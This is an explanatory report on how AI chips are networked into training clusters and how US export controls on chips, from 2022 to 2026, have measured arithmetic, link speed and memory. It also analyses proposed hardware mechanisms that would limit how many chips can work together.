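# Limits on AI chip networking and the design of export controls

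## How AI chips are joined into clusters

Export controls on AI chips require sellers to get a government's permission before shipping certain processors to certain countries. An AI chip, or accelerator, such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The United States introduced the best-known controls in October 2022, mainly to restrict China's access to computing power, and has revised them several times since. These controls mostly classify chips individually. But developers train large models on thousands of chips joined by a network, and buyers can choose and rebuild much of that network long after the sale. Whether controls on individual chips can work therefore depends on what the network contributes.

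### Why one chip is not enough

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts step by step. One chip has too little memory to hold the list and is too slow to finish the training. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) calculates both limits for Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta with 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 810 GB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, of which the calculation treats 80 percent as usable, so holding the finished model takes 13 chips. Training takes 102, because each parameter also needs a gradient (the direction and size of its next adjustment) and some running records, which bring the total to about 16 bytes per parameter.

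Time is the harder limit. The number of chips a run needs is roughly

N = 6PD / (ρFT)

where P is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training text, F the peak speed of one chip, ρ the share of that peak which the chip sustains, and T the time allowed. For Llama, with 15.6 trillion tokens, the top line comes to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A lone H100 running at 40 percent of its peak would need some 3,000 years. Finishing in 60 days takes about 18,500 H100s, which is close to the 16,000 and more that Meta used. With the newer B200 the figure drops to about 8,100, still a matter of thousands.

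### What the chips send each other

Developers have four main ways to split the work, and large runs combine several of them. They differ most in how much interconnect bandwidth they need, which is the amount of data a chip can exchange with others per second. Most of the figures below come from Xu and colleagues and assume that each exchange must finish within a millisecond or two, so they are order-of-magnitude estimates, not thresholds. A run can still work over slower links, but it will take longer.

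In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes different text. At every update, the groups average their gradients so that the copies stay identical. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this exchange is about as large as the model itself but happens only once per update. If each copy of Llama sits on 128 chips, as Meta's account of its run implies, each chip holds 6.3 GB of gradients. The usual method of averaging passes pieces around a ring of chips, and each chip sends nearly twice that amount. Assuming a plausible pace of one update every six seconds, each chip sends about 2 GB/s on average. Completing the exchange in half a second would require about 25 GB/s per chip.

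Pipeline parallelism divides the sequence of layers through which a model processes text. Each group of chips takes a run of consecutive layers and exchanges data only with its neighbors, passing intermediate results to the next group and later receiving gradients back from it. In Llama, one handover for a passage of 8,192 tokens is 268 MB, and meeting a strict deadline of one to two milliseconds requires 134 to 268 GB/s. Over a 50 GB/s link, the handover takes about five milliseconds, but developers can hide part of the delay by splitting the text into small portions, so that a group can work on one portion while the next is on its way.

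Tensor parallelism splits each layer's matrix multiplications across several chips, and no chip has the full result until they combine their partial results. In the standard form, they do this twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. Llama has 126 layers, so each passage of text requires about 500 exchanges. In a group of eight chips, each chip sends 470 MB per exchange, so it needs 235 to 470 GB/s to finish in one to two milliseconds. At 50 GB/s, each exchange would take more than nine milliseconds. All 500 would take nearly five seconds, and the chips would be idle for much of that time.

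In mixture-of-experts models, many layers contain a set of alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Expert parallelism places the experts on different chips, so tokens have to travel to them and back. DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, uses 8 of 256 experts per token, which Xu and colleagues estimate requires 117 to 235 GB/s per chip. A model of that size has 116 such exchanges in each forward pass, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), and each takes several milliseconds at 50 GB/s. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes spreading experts over only eight chips and reports little gain from using more, mainly because of the network. DeepSeek still trained its model with experts spread over 64 chips in eight servers.

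### Two networks in one cluster

Because of these differences, a cluster contains two kinds of network. One joins the chips within a high-bandwidth domain, a group of AI chips with links so fast that they can work almost as one machine. Nvidia's link is called NVLink, and a domain's size is the number of chips in it. The other, the scale-out network, joins many domains into a cluster and is usually Ethernet or a competing technology called InfiniBand. Developers normally keep tensor parallelism inside a domain, along with as much of the expert traffic as fits, and let pipeline and data parallelism cross between domains. Nvidia warns that performance drops sharply when work that should stay inside one domain extends beyond it.

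The boundary is still a matter of degree. For Xu and colleagues, a domain extends as far as the links can sustain the bandwidth and short delays that the work requires, and they set no fixed number of chips. A rule that limits domain size therefore has to specify a speed as well as a number of chips.

When a chip sends gradients to another chip in the same domain, the data takes a short path. It leaves through NVLink ports on the chip and runs over copper to an NVLink switch, which can forward it to any other chip in the domain.

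If the second chip is in another domain, the data crosses the server's internal wiring to a network adapter, a card that can read directly from the chip's memory and cuts the data into packets. An optical module, a small plug at the end of the cable, converts the electrical signal into light. Optical fiber carries the light to a switch, where a second module converts it back into an electrical signal. This switch, called a leaf, serves a set of servers. If the second chip is connected to a different leaf, the packets go up to a spine switch, which connects the leaves, and then down to the chip through the same kinds of parts in reverse order.

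Little of the network between servers has to come from the maker of the chip. Cisco (2026) publishes a design for clusters of eight-chip servers with Nvidia's H200, in which the buyer can choose switches based on either Cisco's or Nvidia's silicon. According to its parts list, connecting the servers takes 2 switches, 192 optical modules and 144 cables for 96 chips, and 40 switches, 3,584 modules and 3,072 cables for 1,024 chips. The number of modules per chip therefore rises from 2 to 3.5 as the cluster grows.

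### Link speeds and domain sizes in late 2026

The basic unit is still the eight-chip server. The current top model in Nvidia's *Hardware Infrastructure*, a guide to its reference designs, is the HGX B300, which has eight chips joined by NVLink and an average of 800 gigabits per second of network bandwidth out of the server per chip. Nvidia also builds chips of the same generation into a rack of 72, the GB300 NVL72. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* gives the GB300 rack's NVLink speed as 1.8 terabytes per second (TB/s) per chip. Its successor, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is now in full production, and Nvidia lists its NVLink speed as 3 TB/s per chip.

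The two networks are easy to compare incorrectly because vendors quote their speeds differently. They quote network adapters in gigabits per second (eight bits to a byte) in one direction, but NVLink in bytes per second with both directions added together. The table gives all speeds in terabytes per second, counting both directions.

| System | Chips in the domain | NVLink, per chip | Scale-out network, per chip |
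|---|---|---|---|
| HGX B300 server | 8 | 1.8 TB/s | 0.2 TB/s |
| GB300 NVL72 rack | 72 | 1.8 TB/s | 0.2 TB/s |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | 72 | 3 TB/s | 0.45 TB/s |

Between the first row and the second, the domain grows ninefold but the speed of each chip's links stays the same, so a limit on per-chip link speed would not distinguish between the two systems. NVLink was nine times as fast as the outside network in the Blackwell generation, but is less than seven times as fast in Vera Rubin. The new scale-out link is rated at 225 GB/s in each direction, which is close to the lower estimate for tensor parallelism, but congestion and shared switches keep real networks below their rated speed.

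Link speeds can also change while the chip's computing speed stays the same. Nvidia first announced Vera Rubin with 3.6 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth per chip and 260 TB/s per rack. At the end of October, *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (Amir, 2026) reported that Nvidia had quietly lowered the published figures. The rack figure is now 216 TB/s. The headline arithmetic speeds are the same as in January, so anyone judging the product by those alone would have missed the change.

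Other designs connect far more than 72 chips. Google's Ironwood system links up to 9,216 of the company's own chips in a three-dimensional grid, where data may have to pass through several chips to reach its destination. Huawei connects 384 chips through optical links, and Nvidia has announced a 576-chip domain with two layers of switches.

### One chip, many configurations

A customer buys a configuration, meaning a chip together with whatever joins it to other chips. A vendor can sell the same chip alone, in a server or in a rack. Nvidia offers its Rubin chip in a 72-chip rack, in two models of eight-chip server and in a four-chip version. All of these use the same silicon, but the largest domain has 18 times as many chips as the smallest.

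The operator can then change the configuration. Nvidia's *High-Speed Fabric Management* says that a GB200 rack, an earlier Blackwell model, starts up as one domain of 72 chips. An administrator can split it with software commands. Nvidia's *NVLink Partition Management* describes how to create two partitions of 36 chips. The administrator logs in to the lead switch, deletes the default partition, creates two new ones, assigns each chip to one of them, and resets the chips. The same administrator can also undo the split. Nvidia built the feature so that customers who share a rack cannot reach each other's data.

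Software can only regroup chips that are already wired together, so a partition cannot extend past its domain. Enlarging the domain requires cables and switches designed for that purpose. Nvidia has sold such a design, and its *NVLink Partitioning* describes a domain as either one rack of 72 chips or two racks of 36 cabled together. The scale-out network is much easier to extend. The owner of a dozen servers can build a cluster of 128 by buying more servers, switches, modules and fiber, without changing the chips.

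### What an export control attaches to

Under US export controls, a seller first classifies its product by matching it against the technical descriptions in a list of controlled items. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, keeps the list. Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090. Whether the seller needs a license depends on both classification and destination, so a chip that can be shipped freely to one country may need a license for another. Even an item outside the list needs a license if the seller knows that it will serve certain purposes, such as a weapons program, or go to certain blacklisted buyers. To apply, the seller tells BIS what the item is, how many units it wants to ship, who will receive them and how they will be used. BIS consults other departments and then approves the application, approves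 it with conditions, or refuses it. A buyer who later sends the item to a third country may also need a license.

A customer that buys 128 eight-chip servers from an exporter could run them as separate machines, or order the 40 switches and few thousand optical modules on Cisco's list and connect them into a cluster of 1,024 chips. The chips have the same classification either way. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes fast communication between chips as a key requirement for training the most advanced systems, and therefore a promising place to check and enforce rules. A chip's arithmetic speed, memory and port speed are fixed when it ships, but the customer largely decides how many other chips it connects to and through what equipment.

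## What US chip rules measure and what they leave out

Since October 2022, US rules have at various times set numerical thresholds for the three chip properties fixed at the factory: arithmetic speed, port speed and memory. Only arithmetic speed appears in every version. BIS dropped port speed from the list after a year and has since brought it back in less direct forms. It added memory later. No version of the chip list measures how many chips a buyer connects.

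### Two tests in October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created entry 3A090, which required a license to export a chip to China only if the chip met two thresholds. The first was 4,800 for the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The second was 600 GB/s for the total rate at which the chip could exchange data with other chips, counting all ports and both directions but excluding transfers to and from its own memory.

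Nvidia's A100, its main data-center chip until the H100 replaced it, met both tests. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 4,992 (312 × 16), and its NVLink ports alone carry 600 GB/s. The H100 far exceeded both limits.

The rule covered only chips that met both tests, so a seller could avoid it with a chip that failed either one. Lower arithmetic performance would have made the chips worse at everything, so Nvidia slowed the links and left the arithmetic performance counted under the rule unchanged. The A800 was an A100 with NVLink cut from 600 to 400 GB/s, and the H800 was an H100 with NVLink cut from 900 to 400 GB/s. The connection to the rest of the server also counted toward the limit, bringing the totals to roughly 464 GB/s for the A800 and 528 GB/s for the H800.

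The limit covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the listed speed, so Nvidia could not have complied by shipping full-speed links and capping them in software. But the limit applied only to the chip's own ports. It did not affect the scale-out network, because a typical H100 server gives each chip only 50 GB/s in each direction, a small fraction of the limit.

The Llama example from the previous section gives a rough estimate of how much the H800's slower links delay training. An H800 sends data at 200 GB/s in one direction, compared with 450 GB/s for an H100. The tensor-parallel exchanges for one passage of text therefore take a total of about 0.5 seconds on H100s and 1.2 seconds on H800s. Training on that passage takes eight H100s about six seconds at 40 percent of their peak. By this estimate, the H800 is about a tenth slower, even if none of the extra communication time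 overlaps with other work. DeepSeek, which trained its V3 model on H800s, organized its software around the slower links.

### The October 2023 replacement

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) had come to much the same view, explaining in the preamble to its revised rule that some chips outside the original limits offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. The revision dropped the test for links. It kept the arithmetic threshold of 4,800, now measured as total processing performance (TPP), and added a second measure called performance density.

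The formula for TPP is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which the industry counts as two operations, hence the 2. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, the seller adds up their results, and if it supports several bit lengths, the seller uses the one that gives the highest TPP.

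For the A100, the advertised 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second already include the factor of 2, so TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. At 8 bits the chip runs twice as fast, so the result is the same. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high for matrices in which half the numbers are zero, which the chip can skip, but the rule uses the ordinary figure. Both figures are theoretical peaks from the manufacturer's manual or brochure.

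Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. The area includes only logic made with non-planar transistors, which in practice means logic made with modern manufacturing processes. A designer therefore cannot lower the density by adding cheap silicon made with older processes. The A100 has a density of about 6.0 and the H100 about 19.4.

The new entry combines the two measures in four ways:

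| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

A data-center chip under 3A090.a needs a license, and the 2023 rule set a presumption of denial for China, meaning that BIS would normally refuse. For a data-center chip under 3A090.b, the seller could instead notify BIS and wait 25 days to learn whether the sale could go ahead without a license. The entry does not cover chips with a TPP below 4,800 if the seller neither designs nor markets them for data centers, so marketing can affect how the rule treats a smaller chip.

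BIS uses the density measure to cover small chips that buyers could join together. If a designer split an H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the 4,800 threshold, but its density would still be 19.4, so it would fall under 3A090.a. In October 2023, the trade newsletter *Export Compliance Daily* quoted an official who said the aim was to stop workarounds that "take certain chips and string them together."

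BIS did consider that buyers could combine many weaker chips, but it responded by restricting another property of the individual chip, its performance density. A data-center chip with a TPP just under 2,400 escapes both paragraphs only if its performance density is below 3.2, which requires at least 750 square millimeters of advanced silicon. Such a chip would be nearly as large as an H100 but have about 15 percent of its processing performance. This makes the workaround expensive, but a buyer who can afford enough of these chips can still connect them.

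### Did the 2023 rule keep the link-speed test?

One passage in the 2023 preamble contradicts this account. Under Topic 21, a commenter asked BIS how to calculate the "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate" in 3A090, which the old rule had limited to 600 GB/s. BIS replied that it "retains this parameter" in the revised entry, but no transfer rate appears in the entry's paragraphs a and b or in the technical notes that explain them.

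The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), the press release for the rule, lists the removal of "interconnect bandwidth" among the changes. The regulatory text is what binds exporters, so the reply under Topic 21 looks like a drafting error. Several entries in the document also mistakenly refer readers to a Note 4 to 3A090, although the new text has only three notes.

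A lower-level entry, 3A991.p, still uses a transfer rate and covers chips that exchange 150 GB/s or more. BIS controls that entry only for anti-terrorism reasons, which does not by itself require a license for ordinary sales to China. This threshold may be the source of the confusion, but it does not restore the limit that the A800 and H800 were designed to avoid.

In the same preamble, BIS answers an exporter's question about how 3A090 and 4A090 relate to 4A003, an older entry for computers. BIS says that 4A003 is based on the aggregate performance of multiple chips, while the two newer entries are based on "the performance of a single chip." A computer is controlled under 4A090 if it contains even one chip above the 3A090.a limits, so a server with eight H100s gets the same classification as a server with one. An eight-chip server with only unlisted chips is not controlled under 4A090,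 and neither is a hall full of such servers. BIS also left switches and routers outside these controls.

### The H20

Once the rules no longer limited link speed, Nvidia could reverse the compromise it had made with the H800. Its next chip for China, the H20, does arithmetic much more slowly than the H100 but has the full 900 GB/s of NVLink and faster memory. The figures below are for the versions used in eight-chip servers, and link speeds count both directions.

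| Chip | TPP | Performance density | NVLink | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 GB/s | 2.0 TB/s |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 GB/s | 2.0 TB/s |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 GB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 GB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 GB/s | 4.0 TB/s |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 GB/s | 4.8 TB/s |

The H20's TPP of 2,368 is just under the 2,400 threshold in paragraph b.1, and its density of 2.9 is just under the 3.2 threshold in paragraph b.2. Even the notification requirement therefore did not apply to it.

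How much this mattered depended on the workload. Training requires a lot of arithmetic for each number read from memory, so it takes nearly seven H20s to match one H100. The Llama run that would need 18,500 H100s for 60 days would need about 124,000 H20s at the same efficiency. That cluster would be very expensive, but its links would not be the main constraint, because the H20 has almost seven times as much NVLink bandwidth per unit of arithmetic as the H100.

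When chips generate text, they have to read the model's parameters from memory again for each new token. Unless they are serving many users at once, they do little arithmetic with each parameter, so memory bandwidth is the main limit on speed and the H20 can be up to a fifth faster than the H100. A rule that scores the H100 almost seven times higher than the H20 therefore ranks the two chips in the wrong order for this kind of work.

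### High-bandwidth memory, and what a network can do about it

In December 2024, BIS added a control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside an AI chip that determines how fast the chip can receive data. Paragraph 3A090.c covers HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" of more than 2 GB/s per square millimeter. A typical HBM3 stack delivers 819 GB/s from roughly 110 square millimeters, or about 7.4 GB/s per square millimeter. BIS noted that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit.

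The control applies mainly to memory sold separately. Once a manufacturer has packaged HBM with a processor, the seller classifies the package by the processor's performance, so the new paragraph did not stop the H20. It was aimed at Chinese chip designers such as Huawei, which had relied on foreign HBM for their own accelerators. They can try to make up for slower memory by spreading a model over more chips. With tensor parallelism, each chip then reads a smaller part of the model, and the time to generate one token is roughly

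t = W / (N × b) + E

where W is the size of the model in memory, N the number of chips, b the memory bandwidth of each chip, and E the time spent on exchanges. Adding chips shrinks the first term. It does almost nothing for E, because with the usual ring method each chip sends nearly the same amount of data however large the group is.

Suppose a company serves Llama 3.1 405B to 64 users at once and stores each parameter in one byte. Eight chips with the H100's memory bandwidth read the 405 GB in about 15 milliseconds. Eight chips with half that bandwidth take 30 milliseconds, but sixteen of them take 15. The chips must also exchange data about 250 times per token, with each chip sending just under 4 MB each time. These exchanges add about 2 milliseconds over links as fast as the H100's and about 20 milliseconds over 50 GB/s links, and adding more chips does not remove that delay.

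This simplified estimate leaves out the startup delay of each exchange, which tends to grow with the size of the group, and the memory that holds each user's conversation. Developers can do most of the combining inside fast domains and send much less over the slow network, but this requires having fast domains. A company that cares more about total output than the speed of each reply has an easier task, because it can run many separate groups side by side.

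Fast links between chips can therefore make up for much of the disadvantage of slow memory. For example, Huawei's 384-chip system has about 3.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth per chip, or about 1,200 TB/s in total. That is roughly twice the total for a 72-chip Blackwell rack, though Huawei's system uses far more electricity. A shortage of memory is harder to get around, since every additional chip needs its own memory.

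### Link speed returns, in a notice and a proposal

The H20 stayed off the list for about a year and a half. On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a license for export to China, according to a company securities filing (Nvidia, 2025). The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof." The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a supercomputer in China.

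Link speed was thus a criterion again, but BIS had not changed entry 3A090 in the list, which still did not cover the H20. Since 2022, BIS has had the power to notify a company individually that an item needs a license because of the risk that it will be used in a Chinese supercomputer. The rules define a supercomputer by the combined capacity of the whole system. The requirement, as Nvidia described it, is consistent with that power.

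The wording is also imprecise. It sets no numerical limit except by reference to the H20, and "combination thereof" could mean several things for a chip with faster links but slower memory than the H20. The controls also covered AMD's MI308, according to Fortune (2025). Because of the controls, Nvidia (2025) recorded a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase commitments in its quarterly results, about as much as the $4.6 billion of H20 chips it sold that quarter.

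The administration softened the policy that summer, signaling that it might allow H20 sales to China as part of a trade truce (Fortune, 2025).

In August 2025, John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, proposed a general rule to replace such case-by-case decisions. Under his "rolling technical threshold," US companies could sell China chips at most slightly better than the best that Chinese companies produce in quantity. The limit would rise as Chinese chips improved.

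A rolling threshold needs a way to decide which chip is better, and for the H20 the answer depends on the measure. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a TPP of about 12,000, five times that of the H20, so the H20 would easily pass a threshold based on TPP alone. But the H20 has faster memory, at 4.0 TB/s against the 910C's 3.2 TB/s. To restrict chips like the H20, the threshold would have to include memory bandwidth, and probably the links between chips, as well as TPP. It would also require good information about what Chinese factories produce in quantity, which is harder to get than the specifications on a datasheet.

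### The January 2026 policy for China

The next change affected how license applications are reviewed but did not alter the list itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain exports to China and Macau. The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. AMD's MI325X also qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit. Nvidia's B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, does not qualify.

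A chip above the 4,800 threshold in 3A090 still needs a license, and being below 21,000 only improves its chance of getting one. The applicant must also meet a list of conditions, including that exports not delay orders from US customers.

The rule also caps volume. The preamble describes the cap as 50 percent of the units shipped to US customers, while the binding text counts aggregate TPP. For a single product, the two measures are equivalent. A chip designed only for China, as the H20 was, could not meet this condition because it would have no US sales. The cap therefore removes much of the incentive to design another chip just below a threshold, but it does little to limit the size of any one cluster. For every million H200s sold in the United States, half a million could in principle go to China, 27 times the number of H100-class chips in the 60-day Llama example.

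The policy requires an applicant to report the chip's interconnect bandwidth, defined much as in 2022 as the two-way transfer rate over all inputs and outputs. Before export, a US testing laboratory must confirm that the chips do not exceed the reported figure. But the policy sets no maximum, so the only limit on link speed is the one the applicant declares. It also does not limit the size of a high-bandwidth domain or the number of servers the buyer may connect.

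The definitions also leave a small gap. If an applicant counts a chip's bandwidth to memory reached over the interconnect as interconnect bandwidth, it does not count toward the 6,500 GB/s limit on memory bandwidth. A designer could in theory avoid that limit by moving memory traffic to the interconnect, which has no limit. This matters less than it would in a permanent threshold for new designs, because BIS intended the policy for chips already on sale in the United States in January 2026.

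The practical effect has been slight so far, partly because of China. Nvidia (2026) reported in August that it held licenses for small amounts of H200s but that the Chinese government had restricted the sales. Shipments made up less than 1 percent of its data-center revenue in the quarter. The chips also face a 25 percent import tariff because they are inspected in the United States, and Nvidia had been unable to pass the tariff on to customers.

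### The thresholds in force in December 2026

The October 2023 performance thresholds still determine which processors are on the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule on data centers that serve Chinese companies remotely, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), adds to the existing license requirements. Neither the rule's summary nor the main changes listed in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, include a new performance threshold.

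Exporters still compare a processor with the limits of 4,800, 2,400 and 1,600 for total processing performance (TPP) and 5.92, 3.2 and 1.6 for performance density. The paragraph added in December 2024 applies to high-bandwidth memory exported separately, and the January 2026 ceilings, a TPP of 21,000 and memory bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s, apply to the review of licenses for China. The US has not reinstated the 600 GB/s limit on links between chips.

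### The case for a simple number

BIS's main argument for TPP is that sellers can calculate it. Many comments on the 2022 rule complained about uncertainty. One commenter pointed out that the rule never defined an "operation," and another doubted that more than a small group of specialists could understand the controls. BIS rejected the second complaint but simplified the entry anyway, after considering and rejecting a handbook for exporters. An official quoted by *Export Compliance Daily* called the result a "bright line." With TPP, a seller needs little more than the chip's datasheet and area.

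The seller may also never learn what network the buyer builds around a chip. If classification depended on the final cluster, a chip that was legal to sell could later become illegal to sell because the buyer had bought more switches.

The 2022 rule covered only chips that exceeded both the arithmetic limit and the link-speed limit, so slower links were enough to escape it. The failure came from how BIS combined the tests, so it is not evidence for leaving link speed out. If exceeding either limit had been enough, the rule would have covered the A800 and H800 for their arithmetic performance and the H20 for its link speed. It would also have covered network switch chips, which move enormous amounts of data, but BIS could have avoided that by pairing a high link speed with a low minimum for arithmetic performance. That test would have been somewhat more complicated than the 2023 rule, but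 sellers could still have applied it from a datasheet.

The critics' best evidence is the H20. It counted as a minor product under a threshold based on arithmetic alone, but in April 2025 the government restricted it because of its memory and links. A published threshold also lets designers aim just below it, and the H20's TPP of 2,368 is hard to see as a coincidence. A fixed density limit covers a growing number of ordinary chips, because newer manufacturing processes fit more arithmetic into the same area. BIS anticipated this when it exempted smaller chips made for markets other than data centers.

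Industry critics instead object that the rules cover too much. One commenter complained that a civilian machine falls under 4A090 if it contains even one listed chip. BIS replied that exporters could otherwise evade the chip control by building listed chips into larger products. Others warned that the controls would help Chinese suppliers, and BIS conceded that this might happen. Adding link speed or memory to the list would worsen these problems because more products would need a license.

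A threshold for memory and links as well as arithmetic would have covered the H20, but it would still apply to each chip separately, so a buyer could connect any number of chips that fell just below it. BIS raised this problem in 2023, when it asked industry for ways to limit how many chips can work together.

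## A built-in limit on how many chips can work together

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ended the preamble to its October 2023 rule with seven questions for the public. Question 2 was about products that BIS could exempt entirely from control list entries 3A090 and 4A090. Such a product might contain chips far above the thresholds but keep buyers from combining large numbers of them.

In BIS's example, the product would contain AI chips, ordinary processors (CPUs) and network cards, which together could form a high-bandwidth domain of up to, say, 256 AI chips. Data would move at full speed within this group, but no faster than 1 GB/s in at least one direction between the group and anything outside it. BIS thought this could prevent the training of large models with dangerous military uses but still allow training at "a small or medium scale." It asked for designs that would be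 hard to circumvent, and for comments on their cost, how soon they could reach the market and whether anyone would buy them.

Under this exemption, a product's classification would have depended on how many chips could work together, which neither 3A090 nor 4A090 takes into account. The outside limit was also very low by the standards of AI clusters. At the usual 50 GB/s per chip, 256 H100s would have 12,800 GB/s in each direction.

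### How the chips would recognize their own group

BIS described one possible implementation in a single sentence. The devices in a group would exchange cryptographic signatures, using keys held in each device's tamperproof root of trust, a protected circuit that stores secrets and lets the device prove its identity. The rest would probably follow standard cryptographic practice.

At the factory, each device generates a pair of keys. The private key never leaves the root of trust, and the manufacturer records the matching public key. Anyone who has the public key can check the device's signatures, but only the device can produce them. The manufacturer decides which devices form a group and stores a list of their public keys in every member. It signs the list so that nobody else can add a key.

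When the product starts up, each device tests the devices at the other end of its links. It sends a random number, the other device signs it and sends it back, and the first device checks the signature against its list. The number must be new each time so that an outsider can't record an old reply and replay it. If the signature is valid, the link opens at full speed. If not, the device refuses the connection or treats it as outside traffic.

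All outside traffic passes through a limiter set to 1 GB/s. BIS described a limit on what the product or set exchanges with the outside, so the natural reading is one allowance shared by the whole group. Separate allowances for each chip would total 256 GB/s, which would defeat the purpose of the limit.

The CPUs and network cards have to belong to the group too. If only the NVLink ports checked signatures, a buyer could send data out through the CPU. O'Gara and colleagues list this route among the likely ways around a limit.

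A signature proves which device is connected at the time of the test, but the device could be swapped afterward. O'Gara and colleagues therefore suggest that chips encrypt everything they send to other chips, so that only devices with the right key can read it. Whoever hands out the keys then controls how many chips can work together. The H100 has circuits for encrypting its traffic with the CPU, but NVLink would probably need its own circuits. Without them, chips could repeat the signature test at random intervals, which would probably be less secure. Either method fails if the owner can extract the keys or replace the firmware.

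### A 70-billion-parameter model at 1 GB/s

Suppose a company buys sixteen of these groups, each with 256 H100s, and tries to train a model with 70 billion parameters on all 4,096 chips. It uses ordinary data parallelism, so each group holds one copy of the model and exchanges gradients with the others after every step.

At 40 percent of their peak, the chips perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. A batch of 4 million tokens requires 6 × 70 billion × 4 million operations, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁸, so each step takes about one second of computing.

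At two bytes per parameter, the gradients come to 140 GB. In a ring exchange, each group sends

2 × (15/16) × 140 GB ≈ 260 GB

and receives the same amount. Over an ordinary network with 12,800 GB/s per group, this takes about 0.02 seconds. At 1 GB/s it takes 260 seconds. The chips would compute for one second and then wait for more than four minutes, which makes training about 250 times slower. If each chip had its own 1 GB/s, the exchange would take only about a second and the run would still go at half speed or better.

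BIS could accept a limit in only one direction, because every group has to send gradients and receive the averages before it can start the next step. A limit on either direction therefore delays both. A vendor could, for example, limit only outgoing traffic and let customers load models and data quickly.

Training on all sixteen groups together would be roughly sixteen times slower than training on one, because a single group can process the whole batch in about 17 seconds without exchanging data with the others. Each group would need about 17 GB/s of outside bandwidth for the sixteen together to match the speed of one. Under ordinary data parallelism, a 1 GB/s limit therefore effectively restricts a training run to one group.

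The company could use larger batches, because the gradients are the same size however much text goes into them. But to make the computing last as long as the exchange, it would need about a billion tokens per batch, far more than is useful. It could also exchange updates less often or compress them, and both approaches have improved quickly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) expects modest near-term benefits from fixed sets but calls their long-term usefulness "increasingly questionable" for this reason.

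A more conventional way around the limit is pipeline parallelism, which would split the model's layers between two groups of chips and send only intermediate results over the slow link. The size of those results depends on the model's width, which is the number of values passed from layer to layer for each token. Llama's 70-billion-parameter version has a width of 8,192, or about 16 kilobytes per token, so a 1 GB/s link can carry about 61,000 tokens per second. One group alone can train on about 240,000 tokens per second, so splitting the model would again be slower than using one group.

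The link is less of a bottleneck for larger models. Llama 3.1 405B is twice as wide, so the link carries about 30,000 tokens per second, but a single group can train on only about 42,000. If the company sent the intermediate results in 8 bits instead of 16, the link could carry 61,000 tokens per second, and two groups would be about one and a half times as fast as one. This is because computing per token grows with the number of parameters, while traffic per token grows only with the width. The limit in BIS's example is therefore weakest against very large models, the ones BIS was worried about.

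### Who sets the limit, and where

In January 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, whose subtitle repeats the heading of BIS's question. They called the idea a "fixed set." According to O'Gara and colleagues, the vendor would group the chips into a pod, and each chip would be allowed to connect only to others in its pod. The chips would test themselves and shut down if they detected altered firmware or an extra chip.

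A group of chips with fixed membership is hard to repair. AI chips fail often enough that operators of large clusters regularly have to replace some, and a replacement chip is not on the group's list of members. O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether a vendor could update the list securely. If an update is possible, the vendor must ensure that the broken chip can never rejoin a group. Otherwise, an owner could report working chips as broken and collect replacements.

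O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap. Each chip again has a cryptographic identity, but it has no permanent partners. It checks the identity of any chip that contacts it and accepts connections up to a maximum number, which only a trusted party such as a regulator can change. The chips check this number periodically and restrict or cut their connections if the regulator has lowered it. This design makes repairs easier. It also lets a regulator set different limits for the same product, such as 64 chips for a hospital and 4,096 for a trusted laboratory.

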